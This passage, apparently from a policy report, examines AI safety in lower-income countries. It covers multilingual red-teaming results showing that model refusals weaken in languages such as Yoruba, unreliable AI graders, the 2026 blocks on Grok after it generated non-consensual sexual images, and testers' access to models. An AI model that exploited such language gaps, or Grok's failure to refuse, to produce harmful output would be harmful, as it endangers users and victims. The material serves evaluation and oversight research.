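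The best commercial models now do far better. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested models in Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. An AI model invented situations specific to each country, with safe and unsafe requests for each, and native speakers checked them. An AI grader then scored how well each model handled the risk and how good its language was. Both scores are quality ratings from 0 to 100, not percentages of safe answers.

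| Model | Safety in English | Safety in African languages | Language quality in African languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.8 | 96.7 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 87.8 | 82.7 | 69.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.5 | 68.5 | 46.8 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 82.2 | 46.3 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 78.0 | 36.0 | 16.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.0 | 32.2 | 8.4 |

GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.6 Flash run on their developers' servers. The other four are open-weight models, and their scores drop much more when the language changes. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemma 4 31B, both from Google, score almost the same in English but 14 points apart in African languages. A hospital in Kano that chose between them on their English scores would not see this gap.

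Size seems to matter more than age. The larger Gemma 4 model loses 19 points and the smaller one loses 36. Qwen3.5 4B is newer than Llama 3.1 8B but about half its size, and it loses almost as much. Extra training also appears to help. AfriqueQwen3.5, a 9-billion-parameter model adapted for African languages, loses 22 points, compared with 44 for the slightly smaller Llama.

The scores at the top of the table may be too high because the grader, GPT-5.6 Sol, is closely related to GPT-5.6 Luna. The International Network had chosen a grader from a different model family to avoid bias. But any bias towards Luna would probably raise its scores in every language, so its small gap between languages is more convincing than its high scores.

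Results from South Asia vary more. *IndicSafe* (2026) collected 60,000 answers from ten models in 12 languages and found 18.7 percent of them unsafe. The rate was 49.5 percent for a Qwen model, 45.5 percent for a Mistral model and 20.7 percent for GPT-4o. *Inspect India Evals* (2026) reports that five models refused every unsafe request in every Indian language tested.

One of those five was Llama 3.1 8B, which did worse in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*. It gave no unsafe answers to 75 prompts in English, but gave between five and eight in each of Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, or 9.3 percent across those five languages. Sample size could explain much of the difference between the two tests. A model that gives unsafe answers 9.3 percent of the time would get through ten prompts without a failure more than a third of the time, but would almost never get through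 80, the minimum that *Inspect India Evals* recommends for future tests.

The 2026 studies suggest that the gap has become small in the best commercial models but remains wide in small open-weight ones. A clinic with little money or an unreliable connection is more likely to depend on a small model. The evidence that the gap has narrowed also covers few languages. Africa has more than 2,000 documented languages, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026), and Azime and colleagues tested ten. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) cites Microsoft research showing that many languages with millions of users appear in only one test. Several developers pledged in February 2026 to test in more languages.

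### Translation, local knowledge and safety training

A model can give a bad answer because it misinterprets the words, lacks local information, or has safety training that doesn't carry over from English, and each of these faults needs a different fix.

At the event that Digital Watch reported on, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example of a translation error. A pregnant woman whose waters break may need urgent care, but in some local languages the phrase for this translates literally as "thrown away water". A model that takes the words literally could miss the emergency. To avoid such errors, developers would need better language data and testers who know how people actually describe labour.

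In Singapore's first challenge, a Thai participant told a model that the idiom "old chicken, mother snakehead fish" described stubborn older women. The phrase usually refers to someone clever or experienced. The model answered in Thai but accepted the false meaning and repeated the insult. A translated test can miss this kind of gap in local knowledge. Bhatia and colleagues point out that tuberculosis is common in India and much rarer in parts of the West, so a health test translated from English may omit the symptoms and care that Indian users want to know about.

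The five models in *Inspect India Evals* that refused every unsafe request differed widely in local knowledge. On scenarios about India's digital identity, payment and document systems, two scored 100 percent and the others scored 60, 40 and 20 percent. Because all the scores are multiples of 20, they may come from as few as five scenarios.

GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, is the clearest example of safety training that works unevenly across languages. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) gave six models dangerous requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, and native speakers graded about 120 answers from each model in each language. GPT-4o mini refused 47 percent of the requests in English and 1 percent in Yoruba. Its answers were harmful 18 percent of the time in English and 41 percent in Yoruba. The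 graders judged that it had understood 72 percent of the Yoruba requests, so poor comprehension was not the main problem.

Qwen3 32B had the opposite result. Only 1 percent of its Yoruba answers were harmful, compared with 13 percent in English, but it understood just 8 percent of the Yoruba requests. In Nigerian Pidgin, which is closer to English, it understood 87 percent and gave harmful answers to 28 percent. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did well on both measures in Yoruba. It understood 92 percent of the requests and gave harmful answers to 6 percent, fewer than in English.

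A model that doesn't understand Yoruba is less useful to somebody who wants to build a weapon, but dangerous for the father who asked about malaria medicine. It might misread his word for a tablet, not know which medicines local pharmacies sell, or leave out the advice to see a nurse that it would have given in English. A test of only dangerous requests would detect none of these faults.

### Graders that fail in the same languages

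AI graders can have the same weaknesses as the models they grade. In the International Network's language exercise, the AI grader disagreed with people on 18.9 percent of answers in Japanese, 15 percent in Telugu and 10.6 percent in Mandarin.

Japan's institute published enough detail to show how relying on an AI grader can change a test's result. It collected 400 Japanese answers from each of two models. Human graders found 81 of one model's answers unacceptable and 30 of the other's. The AI grader caught only 41 and 11 of these, and it flagged no answers that the human graders had accepted. Using the AI grader alone would have given failure rates of about 10 and 3 percent, compared with the roughly 20 and 8 percent that people found. The human graders could see the AI's verdicts as they worked, so the two might have disagreed even more in a blind test.

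Across the exercise, graders disagreed most often over answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful help anyway. The AI grader often accepted these. It also made simpler mistakes, such as not counting a Kiswahili answer as a refusal even though the answer began with the words for "Sorry, I can't".

In the agent exercise, AI and human graders disagreed most in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili for most kinds of risk. The AI graders were usually more lenient. If they are most lenient in the languages they handle worst, a test that relies on them will understate the gap in safety between languages where it is widest. But they were stricter than people in Mandarin, so testers cannot apply the same correction to every language.

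Three studies of Llama 3.1 8B in Yoruba show how much results depend on the method. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) translated the model's answers back into English before an AI grader judged them.

| Study | Result in Yoruba | Who graded |
|---|---|---|
| *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* | Complied with 82.9% of 572 prompts | AI, after translation into English |
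| *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* | About 9% of 75 answers unsafe | AI, with no check by a Yoruba speaker |
| Anyanwu and colleagues | 11% of about 120 answers harmful | Native speakers |

Differences in the prompts explain some of the spread, and the rest may come from what each study counted. The native speakers working for Anyanwu and colleagues found that the model refused none of the requests and understood only 8 percent of them. If a grader counts most non-refusals as compliance, such a model will look extremely dangerous, even though much of its output would have been useless to a criminal.

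Human graders can be unreliable too. South Korea's four reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. The Telugu results rest on one person's judgement, so they are less certain than those in languages with several graders.

The filters that companies place around models have similar problems. Azime and colleagues tested specialised filters on the simple task of sorting requests into safe and unsafe. Nearly half scored 53.1 or lower out of 100 in African languages, on a measure that penalises both missed dangers and false alarms. A deployer in Accra that adds one of these filters to its help desk may therefore get much less protection in Twi than it expects. The problem looks inexpensive to fix, because the researchers' own small filter, trained on African-language examples, was competitive with models up to 30 times its size.

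### Fraud, elections, health and cyberattack

These tests give some numbers for the harms that governments worry about most. The two agents in the joint exercise passed only about 35 percent of the fraud tasks across all languages. The six models that Anyanwu and colleagues tested refused 40 percent of requests for political manipulation in English, 32 percent in Nigerian Pidgin and 12 percent in Yoruba, though part of the drop in Yoruba came from the models not understanding the requests. On health advice, Sibande and Bhatia and colleagues give plausible examples of how a model could fail but no failure rates.

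On the risks of weapons and cyberattacks, the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) acknowledges that safety training can work less well outside English, particularly in low-resource languages. The forum is an industry body, so its members have little reason to exaggerate the problem. Anyone who can use a model could exploit its weakness in one of these languages, so the danger extends beyond the countries where people speak them.

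These tests measure how well a model resists misuse, not how many people are harmed, so they cover only one part of the risk. A refusal rate of 12 percent in Yoruba doesn't show how many people in Nigeria have tried to produce election propaganda with AI, whether voters saw it or whether it changed anyone's mind. A criminal may also use another model, or no AI at all.

### What incident records can show

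Two widely used public collections record AI incidents around the world. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to find them in news articles. The AI Incident Database takes reports from the public, which editors check and group by event, and it also relies heavily on press coverage. Both are useful for learning what kinds of harm occur, but they are a poor basis for comparing countries, because the number of incidents recorded in a country depends on its press coverage as well as on how many incidents occur there.

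For the case of the girl and the malaria medicine to enter such a record, five things would probably have to happen. A doctor or nurse would have to ask where the dose came from, the father would have to name the chatbot, and somebody would have to tell a journalist. An outlet would then have to publish the story online, and an editor or a program would have to recognise it as an AI incident. If each step has an 80 percent chance in a rich country, about 33 percent of such cases are recorded. If each has a 50 percent chance in a poorer country, about 3 percent are. The rich country would then appear to have about ten times as many incidents even if the true numbers were the same.

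Language can widen the difference. Software that scans the news may miss a story in Telugu for the same reasons that AI graders misjudge Telugu answers, and an editor who reads only English may never see it. An incident's location is also ambiguous. If a criminal in one country uses an American model to defraud a pensioner in Ghana, a database could list the case under any of the three countries. A map of incidents by developer would show most of them in the United States and China, wherever the victims lived.

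Some harms would rarely make the news. At the event reported by Digital Watch, Chenai Chair, of the Masakhane African Language Hub, warned that a farming tool with a male voice could increase violence against women in places with high gender inequality. If that happened, a news report would probably describe domestic violence without mentioning the tool.

Few of the countries in the World Internet Conference assessment have stable arrangements for reporting incidents. Drawing on recorded incidents, safety tests and expert assessments, Qiao and colleagues conclude that crime and other misuse, false information, and failures in critical systems have already caused considerable harm. This is a reasonable list of what has gone wrong somewhere, but the priorities could differ in countries where incidents are rarely recorded.

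A country may have few recorded AI incidents because few have happened or because nobody reports them, so an empty record is not evidence of safety or of hidden harm. Hospital records, police statistics and household surveys could help show which explanation is right if they included information on whether AI was involved.

### Where fewer people use AI

A country can have few incidents partly because few of its people use the technology. Someone without an internet connection cannot follow a chatbot's bad advice, so lower use gives the country some protection for now. A high failure rate in its language doesn't by itself mean that more of its people are harmed.

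Suppose 10 million people in a rich country ask a chatbot for medical advice each year, and 1 percent, or 100,000, get a dangerous answer. In a poorer country with the same population, 1 million people ask and 4 percent, or 40,000, get a dangerous answer. The poorer country has fewer cases, but each person who asks faces four times the risk. If the number of people asking there rises to 10 million and the model doesn't improve, the total rises to 400,000. A regulator that judged the danger by the first year's cases would be badly unprepared for that increase.

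Not using AI protects people from some harms more than others. Wrong advice mostly reaches people who use AI, either directly or through someone else, such as a nurse who consults a chatbot about a patient. Fraud, false election material and cyberattacks can reach people who have never used AI. A criminal can call a farmer's basic phone with a cloned voice, and an attack on a power company can cut off all its customers.

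## What regulators outside the US and EU have done about deployed models

In January 2026, three Southeast Asian governments blocked a chatbot involved in publicly visible harm on a large social network. Indonesia blocked it on 10 January, Malaysia on 11 January and the Philippines on 16 January. Malaysia and the Philippines had restored access by the time the European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January.

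The chatbot was Grok, made by the frontier developer xAI. People can use it through its own website and app or inside the social network X. Elon Musk controlled both companies, so the governments could pressure the developer and its main deployer together.

xAI launched an image generator in summer 2025 with a "spicy mode" for adult content, according to Berry (2026), in *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*. By the end of the year, X users were posting photos of real people, including children, and asking Grok to undress them. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which estimated it from a sample, so the true number could be higher or lower.

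### Warnings, then blocks

Malaysia's internet regulator, the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC), blocked Grok on 11 January after sending notices to the companies behind it on 3 and 8 January. The notices demanded technical safeguards under Section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998, which makes it an offence to send obscene or grossly offensive material online. The companies replied on 7 and 9 January. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission issued temporary access restriction against Grok* (2026), the MCMC found that the replies relied largely on users to report harmful images and did not address risks in the tool's design. Users can report an image only after Grok has made it, when other people may already have seen it.

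On 7 January, Indonesia's communications ministry announced an investigation and said that Grok lacked explicit safeguards against turning photos of real people into pornography, according to the Indonesian National Police's *Communication Ministry Probes Alleged Misuse of Grok AI* (2026). Three days later, the ministry ordered Grok blocked under a 2020 regulation that requires online services to ensure that their systems do not contain, facilitate or spread prohibited material, as Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs issued order suspending Grok* (2026) reports.

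X announced new restrictions on Grok on 14 January. Hours later the Philippines said it would block the chatbot anyway. "We cannot make decisions based on announcements," said Renato Paraiso of the country's cybercrime centre, as quoted in Khaleej Times' *Philippines plans to ban Grok 'by tonight' over deepfakes* (2026). The next day the government invoked the Cybercrime Prevention Act and asked the telecoms regulator to block Grok within 24 hours.

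| Country | Blocked | Law used | Restored | Time blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 10 January | Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020 | 1 February, with conditions | 22 days |
| Malaysia | 11 January | Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 | 23 January | 12 days |
| Philippines | 16 January | Cybercrime Prevention Act 2012 | 21 January | 5 days |

None of the three governments needed an AI law. Trajano (2026), in *Grok*, explains that they had already blocked websites and platforms over pornography, gambling and illegal sales, so they had the legal powers and the practical experience. Readiness scores can easily miss this experience, which is a form of regulatory capacity.

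Some reports exaggerate how many governments blocked Grok. SunStar's *DICT blocks AI Chatbot 'Grok' over sexually explicit deepfakes* (2026) lists the United Kingdom and the European Union among the places that had banned it, but neither had.

### What the companies promised and what officials checked

xAI offered the Philippines the most specific promise. It would disable the image and content manipulation features that people could use to make deepfakes, and exclude pornography altogether, according to Manila Bulletin's *CICC to lift access ban on Grok AI* (2026). The government had earlier demanded "concrete, enforceable actions, not just assurances", as BitPinas' *Philippines Blocks Access to Elon Musk's Grok AI* reports. Yet when it announced that it would lift the block, officials were still expecting a formal meeting with xAI to settle the terms.

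The Philippine authorities described their review as a technical assessment, and Paraiso said they had checked the safeguards and were satisfied. But Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026) attributes the finding that xAI had fixed the immediate problem to "information provided by xAI". A technical assessment could involve running hundreds of prompts or only reading a letter from the company, so it is hard to tell how much the officials verified themselves.

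At a meeting on 21 January, X's representatives told Malaysia's communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, that people could no longer misuse Grok to generate or edit pornographic or other sexual content, according to Marketing-Interactive's *X pledges safeguards in response to Grok safety concerns, says Fahmi*. X then sent documents describing what it had done. The MCMC reviewed them and confirmed that several safety measures were working, according to The Star's *X has submitted proof of remedial action over Grok misuse, says Fahmi* (2026). Such documents can show which safeguards a company has added, but they are poor evidence of how often those safeguards fail.

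Indonesia kept its block on Grok the longest and lifted it with conditions. X wrote to the minister promising stronger technical safeguards, limits on some features, stricter internal policies and procedures for responding to incidents. Antara's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions* says the ministry treated the letter as "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision" and threatened to block Grok again if it found violations. Officials said they would verify and test X's measures, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Indonesia lets Grok back online under tight supervision*, but they restored access before finishing the tests.

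Journalists tested Grok themselves during those weeks. Nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain uploaded clothed photos of themselves and one another, and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. They told Grok that the people in the photos had not consented. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* gives the results:

| Dates | Requests | Sexualised images produced |
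|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 (82 percent) |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 (67 percent) |

With so few requests, chance could explain the fall. The second round took place after Malaysia and the Philippines had restored access to Grok. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests, so preventing such images was clearly possible. Reuters did find that Grok's public account on X was producing fewer of them.

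The reporters did not ask for full nudity, and none of them was in Southeast Asia, so their results do not show whether xAI kept its promises there. But the test was simple enough that officials in Manila could have run it themselves, with a hundred prompts and a few consenting colleagues, and published the results before lifting the block.

In June 2026, after all three countries had restored access, Wired still found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Some of the images may have been older than the January restrictions. But guides to getting around them were circulating publicly, which suggests that the restrictions were still fairly weak.

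### Which changes applied worldwide?

xAI made its first change on 9 January, when it limited image generation on X to paying users. The standalone app remained free, as Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports. No country had blocked Grok yet, although Malaysia had sent its notices and Indonesia had announced its investigation.

On 14 January, X said that Grok's account on the network would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that this change applied to all users worldwide. X also said it would stop people generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only where such images are illegal. Those places included the United Kingdom, according to TechSpot (2026).

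xAI's promise to the Philippines was local too. Paraiso said the company would tailor Grok to the Philippine market, as Marketing-Interactive's *Philippines signals possible lifting of Grok ban after xAI pledges safeguards* reports. The promises to Malaysia and Indonesia did not clearly say whether they covered users elsewhere. A woman in Ghana therefore gained from the worldwide change to Grok's account, but she could not count on the stricter limits unless X decided that her country's law required them.

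The Philippine block cannot have caused the worldwide change to Grok, because it came afterwards. The Indonesian and Malaysian blocks came three or four days before the change, so they could have contributed. But X was also under pressure from richer countries. California's attorney general had opened an investigation, the UK regulator Ofcom was investigating X, and three US senators had asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores. Removal would have threatened X's whole business, while the blocks threatened only Grok in two countries. *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (Kurtenbach, 2026) attributes the change to a global backlash that included bans and warnings by governments. The two blocks probably added to the pressure, but there is no good evidence that they were decisive.

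The blocks did more to bring about the promises that X and xAI made to each government. In the Philippines, the companies approached the authorities with proposals, and access returned after the companies made commitments. Henry Aguda, the Philippine technology secretary, also said that if xAI protected Filipinos, it could "use us as reference in other countries". Such an offer gives a company a reason to settle quickly with whichever government asks for the least proof, then cite that government's approval elsewhere.

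India got some results without blocking Grok. On 11 January its government said X had removed posts and accounts after Indian complaints, according to a news timeline carried by LexisNexis. Removing posts deals with existing images, so it did less to prevent new ones than changing Grok would have. Singapore also chose talks, and its regulator was still discussing the images with X in early February, the country's digital ministry told parliament (MDDI, 2026).

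The EU was slower than Indonesia but has gone further in law. Its ban on AI tools that undress people took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to 35 million euros, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026). Indonesia had blocked Grok almost eleven months earlier. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed more AI rules or only had to enforce its existing ones, and treats the Commission's investigation of Grok as a test of whether it can enforce them. X answered Indonesia within weeks, but only with a letter, which will be hard to enforce except by blocking Grok again.

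### Grok kept working inside X

The blocks on Grok in Malaysia and Indonesia may have missed the version inside X, where most of the public abuse happened. People in both countries reported that Grok's website was unavailable but it still worked inside X, according to Newswav's *Grok ban stays, barring safeguard measures*.

The cause is probably how blocking works. A telecoms company blocks a website by refusing to connect customers to the site's address. This works for Grok's own site, but Grok inside X runs through X's addresses, and encryption hides what each user is doing there. A telecoms company could therefore remove it only by blocking all of X. The Star's *No safety fix, no Grok, Fahmi tells X* (2026) reports that Fahmi said Malaysia did not intend to impose blanket bans on social media platforms. That meant only X could switch Grok off inside X.

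People can also get around a block by using a virtual private network (VPN), which makes their traffic appear to come from another country. Trajano warns that bans may push harmful content into less regulated places. Even a perfect block in Indonesia would not stop someone abroad from using Grok to undress an Indonesian woman in a photo and sending the image to her family. The blocks therefore protected people mainly by pressuring the companies, and only slightly by keeping Grok away from people who would misuse it.

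### Brazil, Nigeria and South Korea

Regulators outside the US and EU have acted against large AI and platform companies over personal data. Two of the three cases below involve Meta, which develops the Llama models and owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The third involves DeepSeek, a Chinese frontier developer.

| | Brazil and Meta | Nigeria and Meta | South Korea and DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
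| Power used | Emergency order under data protection law | Fine under consumer and competition law | Supervision under data protection law |
| Demand | Stop training AI on Brazilians' posts | Pay $220 million and change how WhatsApp handles data | Fix the handling of users' data |
| Outcome | Training resumed with new safeguards | A tribunal upheld the fine | The app returned with a revised privacy policy |
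| Time taken | July to August 2024, about two months | May 2021 to April 2025, almost four years | February to April 2025, about ten weeks |

Unlike the Grok blocks, Brazil's case against Meta concerned training data. In June 2024 Meta changed its privacy policy so that it could train AI on Brazilians' public posts. Brazil's data protection authority suspended the change on 2 July and threatened to fine Meta 50,000 reais (then about $9,000) for each day it disobeyed. Meta responded by switching off its generative AI features in Brazil. At the end of August the authority allowed training to resume after Meta agreed to notify people, make it easier for them to refuse, and exclude the data of anyone under 18 for the time being.

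The Brazilian authority gained some control over how a foreign company trained its models, which is rare for a regulator outside the US and EU. It had this control because Meta wanted data from people in Brazil. A regulator has no such control over a developer that needs nothing from the country's residents. The order also covered only the training data, and did not require Meta to test the finished model or make it refuse dangerous requests.

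Nigeria's consumer protection commission fined Meta after investigating WhatsApp's privacy policy for 38 months. The case was about a platform, not an AI model, but it shows that a determined regulator can penalize a foreign technology company and that doing so can take years. Among other things, the commission found that Meta gave Nigerians less control over their data than it gave Europeans. Critics of the Brussels effect expect the same unequal treatment from AI companies.

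Nigeria's data protection commission had imposed a separate fine of $32.8 million on Meta. In 2025, Meta responded in court filings that it might have to shut down Facebook and Instagram in the country. Many Nigerian shops sell through those services, so the threat put pressure on the government. Meta didn't carry it out, and it settled with the commission that October. A country with fewer users might have had more reason to take the threat seriously.

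South Korea's action against DeepSeek was quicker because the company cooperated. DeepSeek removed its app from Korean app stores while it addressed the data protection regulator's concerns. People who had already installed the app could keep using it, and the website and downloaded copies of DeepSeek's open-weight models still worked.

### How much pressure can a country apply?

A company will usually make the change a regulator wants if being blocked would cost it more. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines together have more than 400 million people, and Nigeria and Brazil each have more than 200 million. Even if users in these countries bring in little money now, a company may not want to lose them to a competitor.

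Suppose a country of 3 million people brings xAI $200,000 a year. If its regulator demands a safeguard that would cost $1 million to develop, xAI saves money by leaving. But if xAI has already built that safeguard for Britain, and switching it on in one more country costs $5,000, the company has good reason to comply. A small country's demands are therefore most likely to succeed after a larger country has forced the company to pay for the work.

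X has promised to block some images wherever they are illegal, so a country could pass a clear law against sexual deepfakes and tell X that the law now applies. This would be easier than blocking Grok, but X decides which laws count, and it did not say which countries were covered.

The Grok images were also unusually easy for a regulator to deal with. Anyone could find them on X and see what was wrong, so officials could show that people were being harmed without access to the model or a technical team. The images were also enough to show that Grok's safeguards were not credible. Ang (2026), in *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk's Grok AI*, quotes Chew Han Ei of the National University of Singapore, who said that if safeguards are not credible, "access to the tool becomes a legitimate policy question".

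The father's malaria case would be much harder to notice, because his conversation was private and other parents who received the same advice might never learn that it was wrong. A model's ability to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon is harder still to notice, because the first public sign might be the attack. A government could block such a model as quickly as Indonesia blocked Grok, but only if it knew it had a reason to. The success of the Grok blocks is therefore weak evidence that these regulators could control dangers that people can find only by testing a model.

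Although the harm was this visible, the blocks came late. The generator had been available for months and X users had been making the images for weeks, and a block cannot remove images that thousands of people have already copied.

Trajano wants ASEAN members to agree on requirements that companies must meet before a product enters the market, including risk assessments, safer design of image tools and talks with regulators. She argues that rules would otherwise differ by country, leaving people worse protected in those with weak safeguards. A joint demand would also help smaller members. Laos has little bargaining power alone, but xAI would find it hard to ignore a condition that Indonesia, Vietnam and the Philippines imposed together. Singapore's preference for talks suggests that agreement would not be easy.

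### The power to block can also serve censorship

Governments can block chatbots to suppress political criticism as well as to stop deepfakes that undress women. In July 2025 a Turkish court ordered a block on some of Grok's posts after the chatbot generated insults to President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. The technical means were much the same as those used against deepfakes.

The regulation that Indonesia used against Grok is also broad. In 2022 the government used it to block PayPal, Yahoo and the games shop Steam because they had not registered with the ministry. Malaysian authorities have used Section 233 against people who criticised the government online. According to oliviamiwil's *MCMC temporarily bans Grok over harmful AI-generated content; Musk decries 'censorship'* (2026), Musk complained of censorship during the dispute. DPEX Network's opinion piece *PH's AI ban* (2026) criticises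 the Philippine block as bureaucratic overreach that neglected the constitution.

The governments answered that they were protecting people from abuse. Indonesia's communications minister, Meutya Hafid, called non-consensual sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights and dignity. Malaysia described its block as preventive and proportionate. Trajano argues that religious conservatism does not explain the three blocks, because other conservative societies faced similar harms and acted less aggressively.

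This answer is persuasive for images of children and of adults who did not consent. California and the United Kingdom were investigating the same conduct, and nobody needs such images to take part in political debate. The answer is less persuasive for the rest of what the governments obtained. The promise to Malaysia covered sexual content in general, and the one to the Philippines covered all pornography, including images that involve no real person. Protecting people from non-consensual deepfakes does not require such broad limits, though the two governments may well want them under their own laws.

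The Philippine block on Grok also raises the question of who should have the power to order one. In 2014 the country's Supreme Court struck down the section of the Cybercrime Prevention Act that let the justice department block online material without a court order. Officials used other parts of the Act to order the block on Grok. In the United Kingdom, Ofcom must ask a court to block a site, and the court may agree only if blocking is appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm to people in the country. A similar rule in the Philippines might have delayed the block by a few days, but a judge could also have asked what xAI had to prove before Grok was restored.

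## Who gets to test models and who is warned first

Many dangers, unlike Grok's images, become apparent only when someone tests the model, and what a tester can find depends on what the developer lets them use and read.

### What each level of access reveals

| Level of access | What a tester can find | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public app | How the product answers ordinary questions | Rare failures, and abilities behind the safeguards |
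| Programming interface (API) | Failure rates over thousands of questions | Abilities behind the safeguards |
| Version without some safeguards | What the model could do for someone who got round them | How well those safeguards protect the public product |
| Model before release | Faults that the developer still has time to fix | How people will use the model, and later changes to it |
| Internal documents | The developer's own tests, incidents and decisions | Anything the developer never tested or wrote down |

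An official can use the app to follow up a complaint, but the app is a poor way to measure a failure rate. Suppose a model gives a dangerous dose of medicine in one of every 100 answers. Someone who types 20 questions into the app has about an 82 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. A script that sends 500 questions through the API would find five dangerous answers on average, with less than a 1 percent chance of finding none.

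If a public chatbot refuses all 200 of a tester's requests for help with a cyberattack, the tester learns only that the safeguards stopped those requests. The model may still be able to plan the attack, and somebody may get around the safeguards or steal the weights. Testers therefore ask developers for a version that doesn't refuse.

Testing before release gives the developer time to fix a fault or cancel the launch. Outsiders can test an open-weight model without its safeguards, but only after its release.

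The consumer agency in the malaria case could do much of its work through an API, if the company also handed over the father's conversation and the company's own tests in his language. An agency worried about attacks on the power grid would want an unreleased model with its safeguards off, which is much harder to get.

### Governments that test models before release

The best-documented cases are in the United States and Britain. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) access to major new models before and after release. Later that year, the institute and its British counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Both companies have since signed memorandums with the British government. All these agreements are voluntary, and none involves a lower-income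 country.

The EU's AI Office can legally demand access to a model, but its claim is weaker while the model is still in the developer's laboratory and not yet on the EU market.

Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in their sample lacks the power to act on its findings. The AI Office is the clear exception, since it can restrict or recall a model. If the British institute found a serious danger two weeks before a launch, it could tell the developer and warn ministers, but it could not order a delay. One argument for this arrangement is that a company may show more to a testing body that cannot punish it. But then another part of government needs the power to act, and four in five of the governance bodies that Schwab and colleagues mapped were given their mandates before general-purpose AI existed.

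### What the international network gives its members

Ten members launched the network of AI safety institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It later became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Galdon Clavell and Magaard, who use the old name, count eleven members in 2026 and place only Kenya and Singapore in the Global South. Of those two, only Kenya has a low average income, since Singapore is among the world's richest countries.

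Kenya's early place in the network is unusual for an African country. No African state helped negotiate the Council of Europe's AI treaty, according to Schwab and colleagues. Cameroon and Ghana joined its committee as observers in 2025, after the text was final.

Members compare testing methods and run joint exercises, such as the tests of chatbots and agents in several languages. A small institute can learn how a larger one writes prompts and grades answers, and can have its own languages included in the tests. The two models in the first language exercise were open-weight, so members didn't need a developer's permission to test them. Membership does not give Kenya the right to see an unreleased model or any new legal powers.

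Galdon Clavell and Magaard object that institutes of this kind concentrate on the dangers of frontier models, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and do not monitor systems already in use. Their objection slightly exaggerates, because the joint exercises tested released models on privacy and fraud, which affect people now. But those were laboratory tests, and the network has no programme for checking how, for example, a hospital in Mombasa uses a model.

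### Little time and little money

Even well-connected evaluators have little time to test models. METR, an American non-profit, had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 before its release in April 2025. That is enough time to run existing tests, but barely enough to design a new one when the first results look strange.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard put the average safety institute's budget at $10 million, with a staff of a few dozen. Britain's has far more, so some others must have less. Brazil plans to spend about $4.25 billion on AI through 2028 and has set aside less than 0.5 percent of that, or at most about $21 million, for oversight and governance.

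Researchers without government backing usually start with the API, and checking the answers is often a bigger burden than paying the fees. Suppose a university in Kampala wants to ask a model 1,000 health questions in ten languages, five times each. If each of the 50,000 answers costs one cent, the university pays the developer $500. If a nurse who speaks the language needs two minutes to check each answer, the checking takes almost 1,700 hours, or about ten months of full-time work. An AI grader would be faster, but it may be least reliable in the languages the university most wants to test.

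The largest open-weight models need several specialised chips, each of which can cost more than a Ugandan lecturer earns in a year. Experience is also scarce. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite a survey in which only 37 percent of self-described algorithm auditors had ever taken part in an audit. They also cite a review in which 84 percent of studies auditing online platforms used Western samples.

Access can also depend on where the researcher lives. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a list of the countries they serve, and their terms exclude people elsewhere. The US government can change who gets a model too, as it did when export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable. Because safety tests look like misuse, a researcher who sends a thousand dangerous requests without an agreement may lose their account.

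### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers had been testing unreleased models, so people with access only to a public app or an API could not have used those models to make the same discovery.

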